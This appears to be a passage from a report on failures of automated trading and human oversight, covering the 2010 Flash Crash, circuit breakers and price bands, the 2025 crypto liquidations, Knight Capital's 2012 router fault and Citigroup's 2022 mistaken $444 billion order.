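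By the time prices began to fall steeply, high-frequency firms had built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total, and the E-mini fell about 3 percent. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold shares or index funds against them, which pushed down prices in the stock market too. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Prices fell another 1.7 percent. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $58 million, or less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

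At that moment the exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. This automatic safeguard had been set up in advance to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a given level. According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the exchange paused trading if the next trades would move the price more than 6 index points, about half a percent. Traders could still send, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction. For those five seconds, the exchange operated something like the batch auction that Budish and colleagues want exchanges to use all day.

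When trading resumed at 2:45:33, after a pause too short for any human review, prices steadied and then rose. The fund's algorithm kept running until 2:51.

### The same sale, done slowly

The fund manager had made a sale at least as large within the previous twelve months. It used both human traders and algorithms for that sale, which took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

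The earlier sale took place in a calmer market, so the comparison is imperfect, but it does show that the job didn't require a decision every second. Labour cost was no obstacle either, since a trader at $200 an hour could have watched the sale for five hours for $1,000. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Bart Zhou Yueshen, a finance professor who studied the fund's trades with Albert Menkveld, estimates that selling the way it did cost the fund an extra $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6 percent of the sale's total value.

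Selling the E-mini contracts more slowly would have left the fund's shares unprotected for longer, and a further 1 percent fall on $4.1 billion would have cost it $41 million. But the fund could have sold quickly while still taking the price into account. An instruction to stop selling if the E-mini fell 2 percent in five minutes would have added no delay in normal conditions. If it had stopped the selling, a person could have spent a few minutes working out why.

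### Shares for a cent

The second phase, in individual shares, began at about 2:45, just as the E-mini was recovering. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to shut down after a large price move, and the systems did so. Staff then had to decide whether to restart them.

The traders had good reasons to hesitate. The prices on their screens might have been wrong. Their firms might already have been over their limits for risk or losses, and their computers might have been unable to handle so many orders. Some also told the regulators that they feared a "cataclysmic event" they hadn't yet heard about, because so many kinds of securities were falling together.

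Some firms came back with wider spreads or smaller orders, and some stopped bidding. Others went back to trading by hand, but a person could handle only a few securities at once. Brokers' market makers, who normally fill many orders from small investors themselves, sent those orders to the exchanges, which now had few buyers.

Sell orders kept arriving, including stop-loss orders that small investors had placed long before. With the serious buyers gone, some of these orders reached "stub quotes", which were offers to buy at absurd prices such as one cent. Market makers posted them only to satisfy a rule requiring them to always quote a price, and never expected anyone to trade at them. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a separate study with the same main title, give the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent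 at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50.

About 2 billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 98 percent of them within 10 percent of their 2:40 prices. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), about 70 percent of the securities with such extreme falls were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Market makers in these funds usually protect themselves by trading the shares the funds hold, which they may have been unable to do that afternoon.

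The exchanges' own safeguards may have made this worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price moved too fast, but its rivals didn't. Some people told the regulators that orders went to those rivals instead, where there were even fewer buyers. Other people thought the slowdown had brought in new buyers, and the preliminary report did not settle the question.

### Was stopping to think a mistake?

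Waiting for human review was probably the right choice for each firm. A firm that restarted its system on false data could have lost a large amount of money, while one that stayed out for ten minutes lost only ten minutes of profit. In terms of the first section's test, L was large and D(r) was small.

A market maker that stops trading withdraws its offers to buy, so the harm from its pause falls on those who are still selling. Accenture's shares fell from a normal price to a cent in three minutes, about the time an ordinary review takes. The regulators concluded that one firm's withdrawal may not matter much, but a crisis can develop if many withdraw together.

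The five-second pause in the E-mini had the opposite effect because it applied to everyone, so nobody could sell while the buyers were away. This suggests that human review during a fast event needs a pause that applies to all firms, and that separate pauses at each firm can do harm even when each is sensible. However, the evidence comes from one afternoon in two different markets, and there is some doubt that the E-mini pause ended the fall.

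### The dispute over causes

The regulators attributed the crash to one very large sale, carried out by an algorithm that ignored price, in a market already short of buyers. According to the figures in Kirilenko and colleagues, about 2.4 million E-minis changed hands on an average day earlier that week, so the fund's 75,000 contracts were only about 3 percent of a normal day's trading. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, by Kyle and Anna Obizhaeva, argues that a sale should be measured against how fast a particular market normally absorbs such bets. On that measure, they find that the seemingly small imbalances behind five crashes, including those of 1929, 1987 and 2010, were large enough to have caused them.

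Kirilenko and colleagues had the best data on who traded. The CFTC gave them records that identified the buyer's and the seller's account in every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, across more than 15,000 accounts. They used the first three days to pick out the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding very little, and classified the 16 busiest of these accounts as high-frequency traders. They then compared how these traders' holdings moved with prices, second by second, before and during the crash.

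High-frequency traders did not change how they traded on 6 May. They still bought just before prices rose and sold just before they fell, as latency arbitrage would predict. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers were trying to sell about 30,000 contracts more than long-term buyers wanted. High-frequency traders could hold only a small part of that excess, and they weren't willing to hold even that for long. Slower market makers did change their behaviour during the crash, but they were also too small to absorb the sale.

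The study shows that high-frequency traders neither panicked nor invented a new strategy that day, but it does not clear them, though it is often read that way. Their usual behaviour included selling about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, as prices fell, so an unchanged pattern can still make a crash worse. The study is also not fully independent support for the official report, because the regulators based part of their account on an early version of it, and its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

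Menkveld and Yueshen's paper *The Flash Crash* offers a different explanation, based on the links between markets. It argues that prices of the same thing in different places diverged before the crash. Normally, if the E-mini is cheaper than SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index, traders buy the E-mini and sell SPY until the gap closes. If they stop, a seller in Chicago can reach only the buyers in Chicago. At one point, traders could buy the E-mini for 1 percent less than others were offering to pay for SPY, a huge gap for two nearly identical products. The paper also reports that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. It calls this evidence "suggestive", which seems right, since whatever frightened buyers away could also have stopped the traders who close such gaps.

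The pace of the fund's selling supports the view that a shortage of buyers mattered more than the amount sold. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or about 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes or so, more than twice as fast, while prices were rising.

Aldrich and colleagues used the complete E-mini order book at millisecond intervals and reached much the same conclusion as the regulators about the cause of the crash. They were less sure about the recovery. Reports of SPY trades had been arriving later and later since about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports were labelled as late, and prices turned upward almost immediately. Traders may have come back because they could trust their data again, in which case the five-second pause, which happened at nearly the same time, did less to cause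 the recovery than is usually thought. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea "preliminary and tenuous", and the regulators didn't think data delays were the main cause of the crash.

### The trader in Hounslow

In 2015, American prosecutors accused a new suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them, so that other traders see false supply or demand. Sarao traded E-minis partly from a house in west London. In a complaint quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, the CFTC claimed that the spoofing "directly contributed" to the crash.

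Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes a program that typically placed five large sell orders a little above the market price. When the price moved, the program moved the orders with it, usually within half a second, so that they would almost never trade. Sarao switched the program on and off with a mouse. On 6 May he did this about 14 times, and while the program was running its orders averaged more than 20 percent of the sell side of the order book. He made at least $12.9 million from spoofing between 2009 and 2014. His settlement with the CFTC imposed $38 million in sanctions and a permanent trading ban, according to MLex's *Flash crash trader pleads guilty, agrees to $38 million fine* (2016).

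Sarao admitted spoofing that day but did not admit responsibility for the crash. Aldrich and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused it. They tested whether prices normally fell after large sell orders built up deep in the order book, and found little or no relationship. They add that even if the market would not have crashed without Sarao, nobody could have foreseen it. They can't rule out that some firm's algorithm withdrew from the market when it detected this kind of imbalance. But Sarao used the same program thousands of times over several years, and there was only one Flash Crash, so the program can have been at most one of several causes.

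### Cancelled trades

After the market closed on 6 May, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled all trades made at prices 60 percent or more away from the 2:40 p.m. price. Someone who had sold at 50 percent below that price therefore had to accept the loss.

Cancelling trades protects people who sold by mistake, but it also discourages the buyers a falling market needs. Suppose a share falls from $40 to $15 and a trader buys 1,000. As the price recovers, the trader sells them at $30, for an apparent profit of $15,000. That evening the exchange cancels the purchase, which was 62.5 percent below the normal price, but not the sale, which was only 25 percent below. The trader now owes 1,000 shares, has to buy them at $40, and loses $10,000. Firms told the regulators that they considered this risk when deciding whether to resume trading. Cancellation therefore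 has to be predictable to be useful, and the exchanges adopted clearer rules for it that September.

### From pauses to price bands

A circuit breaker for the whole stock market already existed in 2010, but it wasn't triggered. To trigger it, the Dow had to fall 10 percent from the previous day's close, and after 2:30 p.m. even a fall of that size would not have stopped trading.

From June 2010, the exchanges tested circuit breakers for individual shares, starting with the companies in the S&P 500. If a share moved 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it stopped everywhere for five minutes. But the breakers tripped only after a trade at a bad price, so one mistyped order could stop trading in a healthy company's shares. Exchanges also banned stub quotes later that year.

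In 2013, the exchanges began replacing their circuit breakers for individual shares with a system called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a moving price band. For most large companies, the band is 5 percent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and it is wider near the close. If the average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Accenture's shares could not have fallen from $39.98 to a cent in three minutes under this rule.

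The band blocks trades automatically, but the five-minute pause gives people a chance to decide whether a price makes sense. Because every exchange pauses together, nobody falls behind competitors by taking that time. The market-wide breaker also changed in 2013. It now stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous close, and again at 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day.

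To prevent bad orders, an advisory committee to the two regulators also wanted firms to show, before using an algorithm, that they had considered how it would behave in very volatile markets, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. People would then review the algorithm before it started selling, when there is plenty of time.

Ananth Madhavan, who studied the role of market fragmentation in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012), expected the reforms to help but thought a different trigger could still cause another flash crash.

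### How the new rules performed

The first serious test came on 24 August 2015, when American markets opened after a steep fall in Chinese shares. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds that day, most of them in exchange-traded funds. Trading in many companies' shares had not yet opened or had paused, so market makers couldn't tell what the funds holding them were worth. The prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. One fund that held equal amounts of every company in the S&P 500 briefly dropped by more than 40 percent, while the index was down about 5 percent.

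The bands prevented trades at a cent, but the pauses for separate securities interfered with one another, much as the separate pauses at trading firms had in 2010. Some funds reopened and paused again several times, and the bands also slowed their return to normal prices. The index never fell 7 percent, so the market-wide breaker was not triggered. Exchanges later changed how shares reopen after a pause, so that the price can move further in the reopening auction and other exchanges wait for that auction.

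In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent on four days, and each time all trading stopped for 15 minutes. The market reopened without disorder and didn't reach the 13 percent threshold on any of those days. On the first three, it closed below the level at which trading had stopped. Those further losses don't mean the circuit breaker failed, since investors had real news to react to and a breaker is not meant to hold prices up. Fifteen minutes is enough for a person to read the news, check a firm's positions and change its algorithms' limits. In April 2025, new American tariffs pushed the index down by nearly 5 percent one day and 6 percent the next, which was not enough to trigger the 7 percent breaker.

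The safeguards can also go wrong. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the shared system that publishes the price bands let a few shares trade at the wrong prices. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, which normally cost more than $600,000 each, appeared to have lost over 99 percent of their value. The New York Stock Exchange paused trading and later cancelled the mistaken trades.

The main theoretical objection to circuit breakers is that people may rush to sell before one stops them. China provided an example in January 2016. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 percent. On the fourth day, the market hit both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rules that evening. The thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first pause had good reason to sell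 quickly. The American thresholds are further apart, and a fall of 7 percent is much rarer there, so traders probably have less reason to rush.

### October 2025: a crash without a common pause

Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin trade day and night on many exchanges, most of which share no circuit breaker. On 10 October 2025, after American stock markets had closed for the weekend, President Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from above $120,000 earlier that day to about $105,000, and some smaller coins briefly lost most of their value.

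Many traders had borrowed to make their bets. A trader with $1,000 could hold $10,000 of bitcoin, and a 10 percent fall would wipe out the trader's money. To protect themselves, exchanges automatically sell, or liquidate, a customer's position before the money runs out. No person approves the sale, because a few minutes' delay could leave the exchange with the loss. Each forced sale pushes the price down further and triggers the next. The data firm CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of liquidated positions in 24 hours, belonging to more than 1.6 million traders.

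Like the fund's algorithm in 2010, the liquidation software sold without checking whether there were buyers. Prices also diverged between trading venues. A token called USDe, designed to stay at one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own prices, so some customers lost positions because of a fall that was mostly confined to Binance.

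When there were too few buyers, some exchanges also closed winning customers' positions to pay for losses they could no longer cover. A trader who owned one coin and had bet against another to limit the risk could lose that protective bet without warning, as in the cancelled purchase above. There was no general cancellation of trades afterwards. Binance paid about $283 million to users affected by the mispriced tokens, but most people who lost money in the liquidations received no such compensation.

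A common pause would probably have prevented some of this, especially the deepest falls in small coins, many of which reversed within minutes. It would have given people time to add collateral and market makers time to return. It would have helped bitcoin less, because bitcoin was reacting to real news and regained only part of its loss that weekend. A pause also prevents people from closing their positions, and borrowers would still have owed the money when it ended.

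The harder problem is who would impose a halt. American stock exchanges can stop together because they share regulators and a common set of rules. If one crypto exchange had stopped alone, its customers could have sold on the others, and it would have lost their fees. Some believe that selling moved to other exchanges in this way when the New York Stock Exchange slowed down in 2010.

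## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, an American brokerage and trading firm, made its computers buy and sell billions of dollars of shares that nobody had asked for. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Until then, Knight had handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed American shares. Less than a year later it merged with GETCO, another trading firm.

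This account follows the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. The cause of Knight's loss is clear, unlike that of the Flash Crash, which experts still debate. This makes it easier to tell who had time to prevent the loss.

### The server that missed an update

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders from the firm's other systems. It split these "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. An order to buy 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 shares each. The router had to count the shares bought so that it would stop at 1,000.

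An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, used a counter in its own code to track when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where the router could still run it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's program, which left Power Peg unable to detect that an order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change, so nobody noticed the fault.

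The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new program for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote code to take part and meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. An order marked "yes" would run the new code on servers that had the update, but would still run Power Peg on any server that didn't.

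From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages over several days. A technician missed one server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody checked it. The staged rollout didn't expose the mistake, presumably because no orders carried the flag until the exchange's program began.

On 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and, without a working counter, kept sending child orders long after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that those orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

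### Four million trades from 212 orders

The router's faulty code processed 212 customer orders and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. That is an average of nearly 1.9 million shares per customer order, traded about 100 at a time.

Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies (long positions). It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others (short positions), and would have to buy them back.

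The trades moved prices against Knight. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10 percent. A firm that buys this heavily pushes the price up, then pushes it down when it sells what it bought. Knight's final loss was about 7 percent of the combined $6.65 billion in its two positions.

Knight could not undo most of the damage, because the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks under the rules they had tightened after the Flash Crash. The new circuit breakers helped little, because Knight could lose large sums on price moves too small or too slow to trigger them.

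### The checks that had time to work

The loss would have been easiest to prevent in the days before 1 August. A second technician might have taken an hour to check eight servers for a missing file. To apply the first section's test, suppose the hour cost $100 and the technician would catch 80 percent of such mistakes. With a possible loss of $460 million, the check was worth making if the chance of a mistake this serious was more than about 1 in 3.7 million. The delay would have done almost no harm, because the code was not needed until 1 August.

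Review by a technician who caught only 13.6 percent of mistakes, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, would still have been worth the $100 if the chance of disaster was above about 1 in 630,000. A short program that compared the files on all eight servers would have cost even less and avoided lapses in attention.

Knight had another chance to catch the problem that morning. From about 8:01 a.m., orders for pre-market trading triggered automatic e-mails that mentioned the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these e-mails to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them.

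An hour and a half was long enough to read an e-mail, ask a programmer about it and, if nobody could explain it, keep the router out of the market. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived. A reader would also have had to know why an error about a feature abandoned nine years earlier mattered that morning. The SEC called the e-mails a "potential opportunity" to fix the problem, which seems fair. Knight could have made much better use of it by sending one message to a named person with the authority to delay the launch.

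Requiring approval for each customer order would not have helped. One person could have read all 212 in an afternoon, but the orders were normal, so a reviewer would have had no reason to reject them. The mistakes were in the child orders, which were producing almost 1,500 trades a second. Reviewing 4 million trades at a minute each would take one person more than 30 working years.

### Watching the positions grow

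Knight had people watching the market, and they noticed the problem quickly. At the open, senior staff saw a large position building in the 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of trades, including ones that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. Because the account mixed trades from different sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

The main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades. It gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits for each account, so the person watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its figures that morning were inaccurate.

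Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural step because that code was the most recent change. Those servers still held the old Power Peg code, and orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so more customer orders set off the same fault.

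Knight's loss shows how supervision with a veto can fail. The supervisors saw almost at once that something was wrong, but they wanted to understand it before they stopped it. A rule to disconnect the router first and investigate afterwards would have prevented most of the loss. If the loss grew steadily, the delay cost about $10 million a minute, and disconnecting the router five minutes after the open would have limited the loss to about $51 million. A false alarm would have cost much less, because the router handled only about 1 percent of American share trading and Knight could have reconnected it once staff had checked it.

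### A $2 million limit that stopped nothing

Knight had set a $2 million limit on total positions in the 33 Account but had not connected it to anything that could block an order.

If the $6.65 billion had built up at a steady rate over the 45 minutes, the positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, and an automatic stop at $2 million would have tripped in about 0.8 seconds. The true rate surely varied, and was probably lower before staff removed the new code. But even at a tenth of the average rate, the account would have reached its limit in about 8 seconds.

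A limit that low might have stopped legitimate trading, given how many kinds of trades passed through the account. But a much higher limit would still have prevented most of the loss. At the average rate, Knight would have reached a $100 million limit in about 40 seconds. Losing the same 7 percent on that position would have meant a loss of $7 million. The actual loss would probably have been smaller, because a small position is easier to sell without moving the price.

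Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A router with instructions to buy 1,000 shares should never buy 1,100, regardless of the firm's size or the day's trading volume. This check would have caught the fault as soon as the router exceeded the first customer's order, and it would rarely have blocked a good order. The SEC cited it as an example of a control Knight lacked.

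None of this required new technology. Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

### The market access rule

American regulations already required automatic limits. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so under the broker's name. Their systems must reject any order that would take a customer or the firm over a pre-set financial limit, and any order that looks like a mistake because of its price or size, or because it duplicates another.

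The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why these checks must be automatic and run before an order reaches the exchange. It describes a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Knight's accident, less than two years later, was much like this example but lasted far longer.

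The rule also counts orders when they are sent rather than when they trade. Some firms had asked the SEC to let them count only completed trades, which would have allowed a fast program to send many more orders than the firm could afford before the first results came back. The SEC did let brokers give less weight to orders that were unlikely to trade, if they had a reasonable way to estimate that likelihood. Knight's position limits for its trading groups ignored outstanding orders.

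Competition had led some brokers to save fast traders time by letting them send orders to exchanges without any checks, a practice called "naked" access. The SEC cited an estimate that it accounted for 38 percent of daily trading in American shares. Some brokers considered it too dangerous to offer, but the SEC worried that they would have to offer it anyway to keep their customers.

A ban on naked access therefore solved a problem that careful brokers could not solve alone. Some small trading firms objected that the extra delay would make their strategies unworkable. The SEC accepted that this might happen, and that trading might become more expensive, but pointed out that the ban applied to every broker. Firms still compete on speed, but no broker can now legally win business by dropping the checks.

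The SEC estimated that the rule would cost the 1,375 affected brokers a total of about $114 million to set up and $113 million a year to maintain. Knight alone lost $460 million, about four times either amount. Several firms told the SEC that its figures were much too low, and one put the cost of building suitable systems at more than $2 million a year, with $2 million being about 0.4% of Knight's loss.

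### Why Knight failed its own reviews

Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, staff mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They didn't ask what would happen if the router failed, or notice that PMON couldn't block an order.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used weekend test data to produce real price quotes on the Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't look at whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

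In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule required. The chief executive should have certified that the firm's controls complied with the rule, but certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The wording was an accident, and the chief executive didn't notice the difference. The requirement to certify is supposed to make senior people look hard at the controls, but it evidently failed to do so at Knight.

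These reviewers had months, so time pressure can't explain their failure. A review before deployment can prevent thousands of errors at once with little delay, but only if the reviewer examines the right thing. A second technician with a list of eight servers would have had a much simpler job than a compliance department trying to imagine everything that could go wrong.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule, which had been in force for only about a year at the time of the accident and was meant to prevent several of Knight's failings. Exchanges, which also police their members, had already brought cases. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists one from Nasdaq in December 2011 and one from the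 Chicago Board Options Exchange in September 2012.

### What regulators expect now

Regulators now expect firms to combine automatic limits with testing and a kill switch, which immediately disconnects a system from the market. In Britain, firms that trade by algorithm must be able to withdraw all their unexecuted orders immediately, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. They must also test algorithms under extreme market conditions and assess their own compliance every year. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, and someone still has to decide to use a manual one. Knight's staff would have needed both the switch and clear instructions to press it before they understood the fault.

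The Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) gives some idea of how well firms follow the British rules. It examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many ran these checks on their own servers, so bad orders were blocked before they left the firm. The firms also introduced new algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely.

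Most of the weaknesses were in the work people do before trading starts. Some firms tested their algorithms against too few market conditions, and some had no formal written procedure for deploying them, much like Knight in 2012. The review covered only ten firms and assessed their controls without measuring how often they failed. Still, its findings suggest that firms find it easier to install automatic limits than to maintain careful procedures for changing software.

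Automatic limits are now normal in America too, but some firms set them badly. FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes brokers that set limits at unreasonable levels for their business, or exempted certain types of order from price checks. Knight had a similar gap, because its cap on how far an order's price could be from the market didn't cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, including the 212 orders.

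FINRA also found firms that let staff raise limits during the day without approval or a written reason, and had no adequate procedure for lowering them afterwards. Such a limit can fail when a firm needs it, because traders are most likely to ask for a higher limit when they want to place an unusually large order. FINRA recommends that firms record and approve each increase, return the limit to its old level promptly, and test whether their hard blocks, which reject an order outright, work.

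Some controls are soft blocks, which warn traders but let them send the order anyway. FINRA suggests that traders record why they released an order and that a supervisor review their reasons separately. One firm had no proper system for this until July 2025. According to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*, the broker TD Securities and a firm it absorbed had inadequate pre-trade controls from November 2021 to April 2026. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, apparently about the same case, adds that the price check for shares above $50 allowed a gap of 5 percent from the market, while the exchange's guideline for a clearly mistaken trade was 3 percent. The check also missed orders that clients had changed electronically.

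TD Securities paid a fine of $85,000 for more than four years of these failings. In 2010, the SEC estimated that an average broker would spend about $82,000 a year maintaining and reviewing its controls. A fine of that size gives a firm little financial reason to improve its controls, so the main incentive is still the fear of a loss like Knight's. The market access rule looks likely to survive. When the SEC proposed in 2026 to repeal some of its main share-trading rules, it planned only conforming changes to this one, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026).

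## Citigroup, 2 May 2022: warnings that a trader could click through

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Unlike the orders that ruined Knight, which nobody had to approve, this one brought up two confirmation prompts, and the trader clicked through both. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake in the next 14 minutes.

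Two British regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and large trading firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) agree on nearly all the facts.

### 58 million in the wrong field

A client had asked to sell futures on the MSCI World, an index of large companies in many countries. The deal would leave Citigroup exposed if shares fell, so the trader planned to hedge part of the European exposure by selling shares. The trader could not use a spreadsheet tool that worked out how much of each company's stock to sell, because it was unavailable. At 8:54 a.m. the trader entered the sale directly in the desk's order system, using a ready-made basket of 349 shares.

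The order form had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for its quantity in index units. The trader typed 58 million in the quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order was thousands of times too large.

The trader checked the size in only one field, which normally showed the quantity multiplied by the index's last closing level. The data feed for the closing level was down, so the software used −1 instead. The field displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

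### 711 warnings and two buttons

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. Reading them all would have meant going through 40 screenfuls, which the software didn't require. It offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose the first without scrolling down.

The list mixed 65 hard blocks with 646 soft ones. The hard blocks applied to any order for a single company's shares over $2 billion or 200 million shares. They removed 58 of the 349 orders. Those 58 were worth $248 billion, more than 4,000 times the intended sale. The software still let the trader send the rest with a click.

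Most of the soft blocks concerned single orders that were worth more than $50 million or would exceed 30 percent of a share's usual daily trading. The most useful one covered the whole basket and had a threshold of $100 million. It was triggered, but the warning was at the bottom of the list and, because market data was missing, contained only a message that the total could not be found.

A second pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", did give the total. It listed 291 orders worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

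### Fourteen minutes of selling

The orders went to Citigroup's trading algorithm, which rejected a few because data was missing or markets were closed for the holiday. The algorithm's own controls suspended most of the others after execution had begun.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
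| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade at cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader had chosen a strategy that spreads sales over the day in line with each share's usual trading volume, which limited the damage. The algorithm sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion it had received, but it still sold an average of $58 million, the whole amount the trader had intended to sell, about every 34 seconds.

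One of the controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 percent to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody had reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders. Both regulators concluded that the 5 percent threshold would have reduced the amount sold.

Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 percent below its previous close. The drop lasted a few minutes. The regulators say only that the selling "coincided" with it, but the timing suggests that Citigroup's orders probably caused it. Citigroup lost $48 million.

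### The teams that were watching

The team that normally monitored the bank's own orders was on leave. Six minutes before the mistake, it had handed over to a desk whose main job was to watch clients' orders. Within six seconds of the orders reaching the algorithm, the desk's monitoring screen showed 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, all visibly linked to the same trader. Nobody on the desk escalated them. Staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and phoning other desks and searching the news to find out why it was falling.

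Another team monitored all of the firm's electronic trading, but its system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team e-mailed the first desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. As with Knight's unread e-mails, the software had sent the information to people who could have acted on it, without making clear that they had to.

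The trader found the mistake by accident at 9:07, when they opened a risk report to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected to see that the bank would gain if about $1.1 billion of shares rose. Instead, the report showed an $800 million position that would gain if shares fell, and it was growing quickly. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order and succeeded at 9:10:30.

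The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. Daily Sabah's *UK regulators slap Citi with $79M fine over trading, control failures* puts the total at $78.5 million, more than the bank lost on the trades. The fines gave Citigroup a far stronger reason to fix its controls than TD Securities had after paying $85,000.

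### Why people stop reading warnings

Citigroup had evidence that its traders ignored this pop-up. In November 2020, another trade on the same desk went wrong after a trader closed the pop-up. The trader explained that it appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Earlier that year, internal auditors had found that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks in this system.

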